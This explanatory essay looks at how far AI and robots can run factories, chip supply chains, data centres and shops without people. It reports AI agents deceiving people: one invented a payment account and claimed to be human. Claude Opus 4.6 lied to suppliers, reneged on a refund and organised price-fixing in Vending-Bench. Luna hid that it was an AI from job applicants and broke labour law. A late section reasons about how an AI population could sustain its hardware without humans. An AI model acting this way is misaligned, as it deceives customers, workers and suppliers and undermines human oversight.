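The robots' only task was to pick sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and place them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Each cycle involved three parts and had to take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 for loading, and each part had to land within 5 millimetres of its place. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment (BMW counts ten) with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running and more than 90,000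 parts loaded. The number of cars in the title follows from the number of parts, since the robots' contribution to each car was to load three parts.

Figure wanted its robots to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, with no human interventions. It published these targets but not the rates its robots achieved. A ten-hour shift has room for 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot could misload parts in four cycles and still meet the accuracy target, but it would miss the intervention target if a person had to fix each mistake.

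The published totals of 1,250 hours and 30,000 cars work out to roughly 150 seconds of running per car, nearly twice the required cycle. The extra time may include waits for the line, stoppages or slow early runs, but Figure gives no breakdown. The trial shows that a humanoid could do a useful job on a working production line for months, but not how often somebody had to help it. It also does not settle the wider dispute about robot dexterity, because sheet metal is stiff and the parts arrive in known places.

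BMW plans to use the robots next in logistics. Torka says in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and that the newer Figure 03 is to sort them into a trolley in the order the line needs. An automated train or a transport robot then takes the trolley to the workers who fit the parts to the car. Cameras and sensors check the work and alert the workers to mistakes through their handheld devices.

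The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that most current uses of humanoid robots are specialised and that many require teleoperation, meaning that a person controls the robot from a distance. Teleoperated robots still need human labour, although the operator doesn't have to be on the factory floor.

### Warehouses and lorries

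Moving goods is easier to automate than assembling them. The federation counted 117,500 professional robots sold for transport and logistics in 2025, up 21%. The count covers a sample of 238 service robot suppliers, so the true total is probably higher.

Amazon, the largest user, announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. At the time it employed about 1.5 million people. In many of its warehouses, a flat robot drives under a tall set of fabric shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the item the customer ordered. The worker no longer has to walk miles of aisles, but still has to pick one object out of a crowded bin, which is difficult for a robot because the objects differ so much and often hide one another.

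In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that puts items into these bins and takes them out. Amazon's engineers reported that their stowing system had put away more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse, at about the speed of a person. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of the types of item it stocks, and alerts a person to take over when it can't move something. This is progress on a task that warehouse robots had long been unable to do. But if the remaining quarter is spread throughout the building, people must be near every part of it, as with Timothy B. Lee's examples of mines and telephone poles.

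Lorries now drive themselves on a few routes. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, Paccar, though the software still did the driving. Another American company, Kodiak, has supplied lorries that carry sand across a Texas oil field with nobody on board. Motorways and private roads are the easiest places to start because they have fewer pedestrians and junctions than town streets.

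Trucks also need people to inspect them before they leave, refuel them, load and secure the cargo, change burst tyres and unload at the other end. American rules require the driver of a truck that has stopped on a highway to set out warning triangles within ten minutes, which a truck without a driver cannot do. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead, and the regulator refused in 2024 but granted a waiver the following year. The waiver was enough to remove that job, but changing a tyre without a person would take a machine at the roadside.

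### Software that orders the stock

Somebody or something also has to decide what the lorries carry. Shops and factories have let software make routine orders for decades. The usual rule is to order more when stock falls to a set level:

reorder level = daily sales × days until delivery + safety stock

If a shop sells 20 lamps a day, waits five days for a delivery and keeps 30 in reserve, its inventory software orders more when 130 are left. People set the reserve, choose the suppliers and step in when sales change suddenly. Agents built on language models might take over these tasks, because they can read a supplier's email or a report of a port strike as well as numbers.

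Researchers often test such decisions with the beer game, which management schools have used for teaching since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week, every player sees the orders coming in and decides how much to order from the next business up the chain. Orders and deliveries take time to arrive. Unsold beer costs money to store, and running out costs more. The team tries to minimize the total cost.

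People play it badly. In the version that John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed in 1989, customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight for the rest of the game. The retailer runs short and orders extra to catch up. The wholesaler sees an even bigger jump in orders and orders extra too, and so on up to the brewery. Since deliveries are slow, players forget what they have already ordered and order it again. Weeks later all the beer arrives at once. The costs of Sterman's teams were about ten times what a simple ordering rule would have produced.

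Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language-model agents play the game in 2025, with one agent running each business. They reported that the best arrangement cut total costs by up to 67% compared with teams of students. But the students set a low standard. If they played about as badly as Sterman's teams, a 67% cut would still leave costs at about three times what his simple rule achieves. The game also has only one product, fixed delivery times and no dishonest suppliers. The result is good evidence that language models can avoid a well-known human mistake, but much weaker evidence that a company could leave its purchasing to them.

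Automated purchasing has had some success on narrower tasks. In 2021 Walmart let a chatbot from Pactum negotiate terms with 89 suppliers in Canada. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Walmart's buyers set the limits within which it could bargain and chose smaller suppliers that they had no time to negotiate with.

### Why people are still there

Small faults multiply along a production line. Fang and his colleagues work through a line with 50 stations, in which every station must succeed for the line to complete a cycle. If each station succeeds with probability ρ, the whole line succeeds with probability ρ⁵⁰. The effect on staffing is clearer if the line also has the 84-second cycle that BMW required:

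| Success rate of each station | Cycles without a fault | Average time between faulty cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 29 minutes |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 4.7 hours |

At a 99% success rate, somebody has to stand by the line all day, while at 99.99% a technician could look after several lines, perhaps from another building. These rates are assumptions, and real lines keep small stocks of parts between stations so that one fault doesn't stop everything. All three authors also work with a robotics company, LeTau Robotics, which gives them a reason to emphasise how much manufacturing could change with better robots. But the arithmetic explains why a robot that succeeds 99% of the time can look excellent in a demonstration and still need a minder in a factory.

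Robots need people to repair them even if they rarely break down. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure 02, because joints, electronics and heat are concentrated in a narrow space. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. UBTECH says that quick-release arms on its new Walker S3 cut repair time by 76%. If a plant had 1,000 robots, and each broke down once per 100 hours of work and took a technician four hours to repair, ten robots would break down every hour and keep 40 technicians busy. Cutting repair time by 76% would reduce the number of technicians to about ten. To run without any technicians, the plant would need machines that could diagnose and repair the robots, and something to repair those machines.

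Changeovers, when a line switches from one product to another, also take skilled work. Engineers may have to fit new grippers, rewrite programs and check the first pieces, which can take days or weeks. The smallest batch worth making is roughly

minimum batch = (fixed costs + changeover cost) / (price − cost of each extra unit)

With no other fixed costs, a changeover that costs $20,000 pays for itself after 2,000 units if each sells for $10 more than it costs to make. The most automated plants therefore tend to make millions of nearly identical things. Much of a changeover consists of programming, so better AI could help most by reducing its cost. If a robot could learn the new job from a few demonstrations and the changeover cost only $500, 50 units would be enough.

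Soft and tangled materials also cause trouble, because they change shape when a robot picks them up. A cable bends differently each time, and cloth folds over on itself. Fang and colleagues estimate that robots can do about 95% of the work of picking and placing rigid electronic parts, but only 30–50% of the work with flexible cables, tight connectors and delicate insertions. Tesla met this problem in 2018, when it built a machine to lay fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Musk later told investors that human hands are much better than machines at picking up pieces of fluff. Tesla eventually found that the cars were no noisier without the mats, so it removed the mats and the machine.

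Redesigning the product in this way is often cheaper than building a better robot hand, but some cables and seals cannot be removed. A factory that automates 70% of its tasks still needs heating, parking, break rooms and safety barriers for the people who do the other 30%. Fang and colleagues guess that a factory could do without these only once robots can handle 90–98% of its manual tasks, depending on the industry.

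## What AI would need in order to manufacture itself

A humanoid that loads sheet metal does one step in making one product. To manufacture itself, AI would need machines to do every step of a much longer process, from researching the next model to repairing the servers that run it. People could probably hand over some of these steps fairly soon. Chipmaking is much harder to hand over, because it depends on thousands of suppliers and on specialists whose know-how nobody has fully written down.

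### Designing and training the next model

Training a model takes data, computing time, electricity and extensive research, and produces a file of numbers. Only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, can afford to train the most capable models. AI agents do more of the work in training than in any later stage, because almost all of that work happens on computers.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. The index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI, to level 5, with no human. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August,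 up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic reported these figures about itself, just as OpenAI reported its own 46% success rate on short research tasks. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Levels 3 and 4 differ in how closely a person directs the task, so a generous rater could move a lot of work from one to the other.

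Handing more tasks to AI doesn't necessarily speed up progress, so Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for pace. Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects one year to bring two years' worth of progress at the pace expected without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. For most of 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling. In July it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was below the threshold and "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research staff, and in August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

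METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of that share, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

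On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them. It has forecast a doubling but has not reported seeing a sustained one. METR is more inclined to think the doubling has already happened. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they hadn't.

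Outsiders can't settle how much AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The acceleration is also hard to see in the models Anthropic has released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but says the unreleased ones rule this out. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the real gains because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

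Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. That sounds incompatible with a doubling of progress, but Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how both could be true:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole would go 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this effect. Once Claude was writing most of its code, human review of the code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. (Employees may also simply overestimate how much AI helps them.)

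People are still needed at this link for more than review. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR reported no sign of a serious bottleneck ahead, so AI will probably take over this link first.

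### Chip design

Chip designers start with a list of requirements and finish with a file that describes every transistor and wire. A mask maker turns the file into patterned plates, which the chip factory uses to print the circuit. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, which went on sale in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, too many to draw by hand. Software has placed and connected chip components for decades. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell about three-quarters of this software.

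Engineers still choose the overall design and spend much of their time looking for mistakes. A mistake can delay a chip by months, because the factory needs new masks and has to make the chip again. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of custom chip projects got a working design on the first attempt. Google has used machine learning to arrange parts of its AI chips since about 2020, though outside researchers dispute how much better its layouts are than those of ordinary software. AI has good prospects in chip design because a simulator can check most of a design before the chip is made.

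### Silicon, gases and chemicals

Furnaces heat quartz with carbon to make silicon that is about 99% pure. Chemical plants turn this silicon into a liquid, distil it and recover silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion. Other plants melt the purified silicon, pull a single large crystal from it and saw the crystal into wafers, the thin discs on which factories make chips.

Cotra's outline of the chain starts with mines for high-purity quartz. Manufacturers use most of that quartz for the crucibles that hold molten silicon for wafers, because an ordinary crucible would contaminate the crystal. Two companies at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, produce most of the world's supply. Hurricane Helene stopped both in September 2024. One restarted within about two weeks, and crucible makers had stocks, so chip production continued. A longer stoppage would have tested whether crucible makers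 could switch to synthetic quartz, which costs more.

Five companies make more than 80% of the wafers, and a few Japanese firms make nearly all the most advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in the printing process. A modern chemical plant runs day and night under computer control with only a few operators per shift, so automating the routine work would save little labour. The remaining workers mostly take samples, replace valves and find leaks.

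### Lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Inside each machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors and polishes them so finely that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high.

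A machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers. Skilled workers put the modules together in clean rooms, test them, take the machine apart for shipping and rebuild it at the customer's factory. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024. An automatic assembly line makes little sense at that volume, so assembling them involves barely any of the automation common in car plants.

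### The chip factory

A chip factory takes in wafers, masks, gases, chemicals, very pure water and electricity, and produces wafers covered in finished chips. Each wafer goes through more than 1,000 steps over three months or longer. Machines coat it, print a pattern, etch away the exposed material, add atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface and start again on the next layer. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

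In a chip factory, vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software picks the next step and loads the settings. In a conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee says he expects that most routine work in these factories is already automated, so he doubts that automating the rest would make them much faster. The people left are mainly technicians who maintain the machines and engineers who work out why chips are failing.

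Their work is hard partly because it takes so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of wafers get through all of them undamaged. At 99.99%, 90% do. The 50-station production line in Fang's example could tolerate a much higher error rate.

A wafer that survives every step will still have bad chips on it. The share of good chips is called the yield, and a simple model of it is

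yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90%, while a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 45%. If D were five times as high, the phone chip's yield would fall to 61% and the AI chip's to under 2%. Designers soften the effect by including spare circuits, but a new factory can have every machine in place and still produce almost no usable AI chips until its engineers find the sources of the defects.

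The machines also wear out. Etching machines eat away the rings and linings of their chambers. A factory needs a steady supply of seals, pumps, valves, filters and lamps from thousands of firms, most of which have suppliers of their own. Many of these parts are specialised, and a substitute that looks identical may shed particles that ruin the chips. An AI that could run the factory would still have to make these parts or obtain them elsewhere.

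That leaves tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have gained from experience and nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Intel's Copy Exactly! method, in use since the 1990s, supports his view. Each new factory duplicates the equipment, settings and procedures of one that works, down to details that seem irrelevant. Intel adopted the method because its engineers couldn't always tell which differences would reduce the yield.

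### TSMC in Arizona

In May 2020 TSMC announced that it would build a factory in Phoenix, Arizona, and start production in 2024. Construction began in 2021. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production to 2025 because the site had too few workers with the skills to install the equipment, and said that the company would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train them. TSMC had also sent hundreds of American recruits to its Taiwanese factories, many of them for a year or more. In the summer of 2024 about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan.

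The factory began volume production in late 2024, slightly ahead of the revised date. Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan.

Sceptics and optimists can both cite this case. TSMC needed more than three years and about a thousand people from Taiwan, even though it had made the same generation of chips for years and had its usual suppliers, plenty of money and help from the American government. But tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the delay. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said a factory in Arizona took at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan, and blamed permits and construction rules as well as the shortage of workers. The good yields also show that the know-how can move to a new country and a new workforce within a few years.

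However, TSMC moved this know-how to Arizona by moving people. Nobody tested whether the recruits could have learned it from documents and machine records alone, as an AI would have to if the experts were gone. Arizona is therefore good evidence that a clever newcomer with the manuals couldn't quickly start a chip factory, but it shows little about what an AI could do after working beside the experts for years.

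### Memory and packaging

A processor needs very fast memory to run a large model well. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of the memory that AI chips use. They thin memory chips, stack 8 or more of them and join the layers with thousands of tiny vertical wires. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks next to the processor on a shared base. TSMC does most of this packaging for AI chips too, and for a time it sent wafers from Arizona to Taiwan to be packaged.

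Machines do nearly all the placing and bonding, because the connections are too small for human hands. But if a package has eight memory stacks and each bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 8% of packages will have at least one bad stack, which can waste an expensive processor. Packaging also requires insulating film, and the Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the film used in the base of high-end processors.

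### The data centre and its power

Data centres turn finished processors, network switches, buildings, electricity and cooling into computing time. Several Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn and Quanta, assemble most of the servers. One of Nvidia's racks from 2024 holds 72 processors and more than 5,000 copper cables, which robots still struggle to handle. A large site needs thousands of builders and electricians for a year or two, and then perhaps a few hundred people to run it.

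That rack uses about 120 kilowatts, so a site with 8,000 of them needs roughly a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Almost all this electricity becomes heat. Pumps send liquid past the processors, and chillers or cooling towers release the heat outside. Software controls the pumps and the power supply with little human help, and a modern gas-fired power station may need only a few dozen staff. But crews still have to clear trees from power lines, inspect turbines and repair storm damage over a huge area.

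Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers now wait years for delivery. Large transformers can also take two to four years to arrive. Most are built to order, so workers wind much of the copper by hand. Solar panels are easier to make, because they have no moving parts and highly automated factories already produce them by the million. An AI designing its own supply chain would probably prefer solar panels, though it would then need batteries.

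### How long the hardware would last

If the supply of new parts stopped, AI could not replace processors as they failed. In 2024, Meta reported that a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors training its Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Faulty processors caused 148 of them, and the processors' memory caused another 72. Those 220 faults are equivalent to 1.3% of the processors in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

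If processors fail permanently at a steady rate λ, the share still working after t years is e^(−λt). Meta's 9% could be too high or too low an estimate of λ. Restarting fixes some faults, so the permanent rate may be nearer 3%, but ageing could push it well above 9%.

| Permanent failures per year | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
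| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | 91% | 64% | 41% | 7.7 years |
| 20% | 82% | 37% | 14% | 3.5 years |

The table assumes somebody can move working parts out of broken servers. H100s usually sit eight to a server. If nobody could do repairs, and every failed processor put its whole server out of use, the failure rate of 9% per processor would become 72% per server, and half the servers would be gone in about a year. In practice, the other seven processors can often keep working. Meta's software restarted most interrupted jobs automatically, and staff had to step in significantly only three times in the 54 days. But the software was working around the broken machines, which technicians still had to fix.

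Careful design could make servers fail much less often. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel cylinder filled with nitrogen and left it on the seabed off Orkney for two years. Six failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a control group on land, so the failure rate was about one-eighth as high. But the servers used ordinary processors, which run much cooler than AI chips, and they got their power through a cable from the shore.

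Power is the more urgent problem. Data centres commonly store enough diesel for one to three days. If the grid failed and nobody repaired it, most would stop within the week, though nearly all their processors would still work. From these figures, my best estimate is that half the computing capacity would be lost in days without a working grid, in one to several years with power but no repairs, and in roughly four to twenty years with both.

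### Ways round the chip factory

Cotra gives two answers to Lee's scenario in which the workers vanish. First, AI companies would by then have trained their systems on the workers' tacit knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. Second, the systems might have become good enough at learning to start badly and improve by trial and error. She sees strong pressure to try, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make.

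An AI could more plausibly learn chipmaking know-how by working beside people than by trial and error alone. A chip factory records a great deal of data, and an AI could study which repairs followed which faults on every machine, while a technician knows only a few machines. Some of the know-how would be missing from the data, such as how tight a fitting should feel, but cameras and robots with touch sensors could capture part of it. Trial and error alone would be slow because a full pass through the factory takes three months, so an AI that had to see finished chips before trying again would get four attempts a year. It could test single steps in hours and run many tests at once, but the worst faults come from interactions between distant steps, which single-step tests would miss.

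The profit motive is also weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, asked who would bother to train an AI on the many obscure components that chip-making needs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots, which don't exist yet, to handle them. She thinks AI companies could take over the work themselves if suppliers were slow to automate. That is plausible for a server maker but much less so for 5,000 suppliers of precision parts.

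An AI that had the know-how could instead direct human workers. During the pandemic, ASML specialists who could not travel used augmented-reality headsets to guide engineers at customers' factories. Headsets would therefore reduce the number of experts an AI needs on site well before robots could replace the technicians. But the engineers ASML guided were already familiar with the machines, so this is weak evidence that an AI could guide unskilled workers in the same way.

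Making older chips would remove the need for ASML's most difficult machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, came from a generation of factories that didn't use them, and several companies still make chips of that generation. It had 8 gigabytes of memory and could read 34 gigabytes a second. The 100-gigabyte model from the earlier example would fit on 13 such chips. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), every chip must read its share of the model, about 7.7 gigabytes, which takes 0.23 seconds. The chips would therefore produce about four tokens a second, roughly a person's reading speed. Two H100s, which each read 3,350 gigabytes a second, could produce about 67 tokens a second.

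Old chips could therefore keep a model running, though slowly. Training a new model on them would be far harder, and Google's chip couldn't do it at all because it handled only low-precision arithmetic. The older factories still need pure silicon, photoresist, lithography machines and hundreds of process steps. An AI that relied on them would have fewer things to learn to make, but still a very large number.

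An AI population could run on existing hardware while it developed the means to make more. If it needed only half its processors, it would have about 7.7 years at Meta's failure rate, provided it could keep the grid up and do its own repairs. TSMC took more than three years to open one factory in Arizona with every supplier still in business, so an AI that started from nothing would probably run out of time. One that already had robots in the chip factories and at their main suppliers would have a much better chance.

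## Businesses managed by AI

Since early 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has put them in charge of an office vending shop, a boutique and a café, while people stack the shelves and make the coffee. The vending shop began to make money after Andon and its partner Anthropic rebuilt much of the system. The boutique had not made a profit by September 2026, and the café had not by November.

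### How an agent runs a shop

A language model does nothing between requests, so ordinary software has to start it whenever a message arrives or a timer runs out. The agent then works in a loop. It reads new messages, the accounts and its own notes, decides what to do, and calls a tool, such as one that emails a supplier. Then it writes down what it will need later.

The notes matter because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and months of emails don't fit. The agent loses anything that drops out of the window before it has made a note, and a note helps only if the agent later looks it up.

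In the first vending shop, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran this loop for a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, talk to customers on Slack and email Andon's staff, who restocked the fridge and secretly played the part of the wholesaler. It found suppliers of unusual goods quickly and refused orders for harmful ones. But Anthropic also describes failures at every step of the loop:

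- Reading: Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon employee who did not exist.
- Deciding: A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.
- Acting: For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.
- Remembering: A customer pointed out that nearly everyone who got the 25% staff discount was staff. Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then went back to offering them within days.

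The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For about a day, Claudius also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Andon Labs was also running agents elsewhere, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none had made a meaningful profit, although the company's staff regularly stepped in to help.

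### Checklists and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's second phase, in which it did much better. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Weekly losses became rare, and the business opened branches in Anthropic's New York and London offices.

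The models, tools and instructions all changed together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure that required it to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, was supposed to act as chief executive and supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived. However, it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour Cash's management. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour Cash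 tended to miss the same things as Claudius. A company made up entirely of agents running on the same model would have this problem too, however many layers of management it had.

People could still fool both of them. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a copy of the shop in their newsroom. They talked the AI into giving goods away and used forged board documents to suspend the shop's chief executive.

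### A simulated year of vending

Andon also has a simulated version of the business, Vending-Bench, for comparing models under the same conditions. In the second edition, from November 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom overcharge or go out of business, and deal with late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end.

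Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 when the test came out. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, 16 times its starting money. Andon estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so by that estimate both models missed most of the available profit.

Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and organised a price-fixing ring in a version with several competing machines. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Claudius lost money because it was too eager to please, but a model without that eagerness may cheat customers instead.

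### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon opened its next business, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to Observer, Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to run the shop. Luna, which at first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the logo, chose the stock, set the prices and found contractors to fit out the shop. It held about 20 job interviews over Google Meet with the camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), and hired two full-time workers. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that telling them would put good ones off.

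SFist reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day but reached one of its employees, who came in at the last minute. It also ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and too many toilet seat covers, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

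In August, Andon announced that Luna had dismissed one of its workers, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Eventually Andon's staff told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

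Luna was much quicker to find a replacement. It recommended somebody who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). One of the remaining workers told Pirate Wires that his boss was "a damn near non-entity".

Humans still make some of the decisions at Andon Market, so Petersson's description of Andon's businesses as having no human "decision-makers", reported by Fortune (2026), is an exaggeration. Andon's staff signed the lease, helped with the permits, and formally employ and pay the workers. Monitoring software checks Luna's actions against its instructions and alerts Andon's staff when Luna breaks a rule. According to Luna's answers in an interview with Sherwood News, an Andon employee approves some of its spending, and Luna refers big purchases and changes to opening hours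 to the board. Andon has had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

etailment reports that just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and using Claude had cost about the same. Luna's high prices probably hurt the business. It was asking $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

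These accounts almost certainly understate the loss. If the takings went back into the budget, the shop spent about $60,000 in all. Five months' rent came to $37,500 and the AI cost $20,000, which leaves only $2,500 for stock, building work and wages. Andon must therefore have paid some costs from another account.

The shop would have been hard for anyone to run at a profit. Rent and AI together cost about $11,500 a month. If half of each sale was left after paying for the goods, the shop needed to sell $23,000 a month to cover those two costs alone, and it was selling about $4,000. A human manager would have saved the AI bill but needed a salary, and the shop's total sales were only slightly more than a full-time worker earns on San Francisco's minimum wage.

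Andon Market is also not a typical shop. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna, says that some people visit out of curiosity about the AI. The shop's lead attendant told Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that the staff weren't pushing sales and wanted to see what went right and wrong. Andon's main customers are AI laboratories, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, and the company benefits from publicity whether its agents succeed or fail.

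### The café in Stockholm

Andon opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with two baristas and an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). It also made some decent deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026).

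Mona was much worse at buying supplies. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in for it on his day off. Mona also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. An Andon employee quoted by Landymore explained that Mona forgot earlier orders once they had left its context window. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

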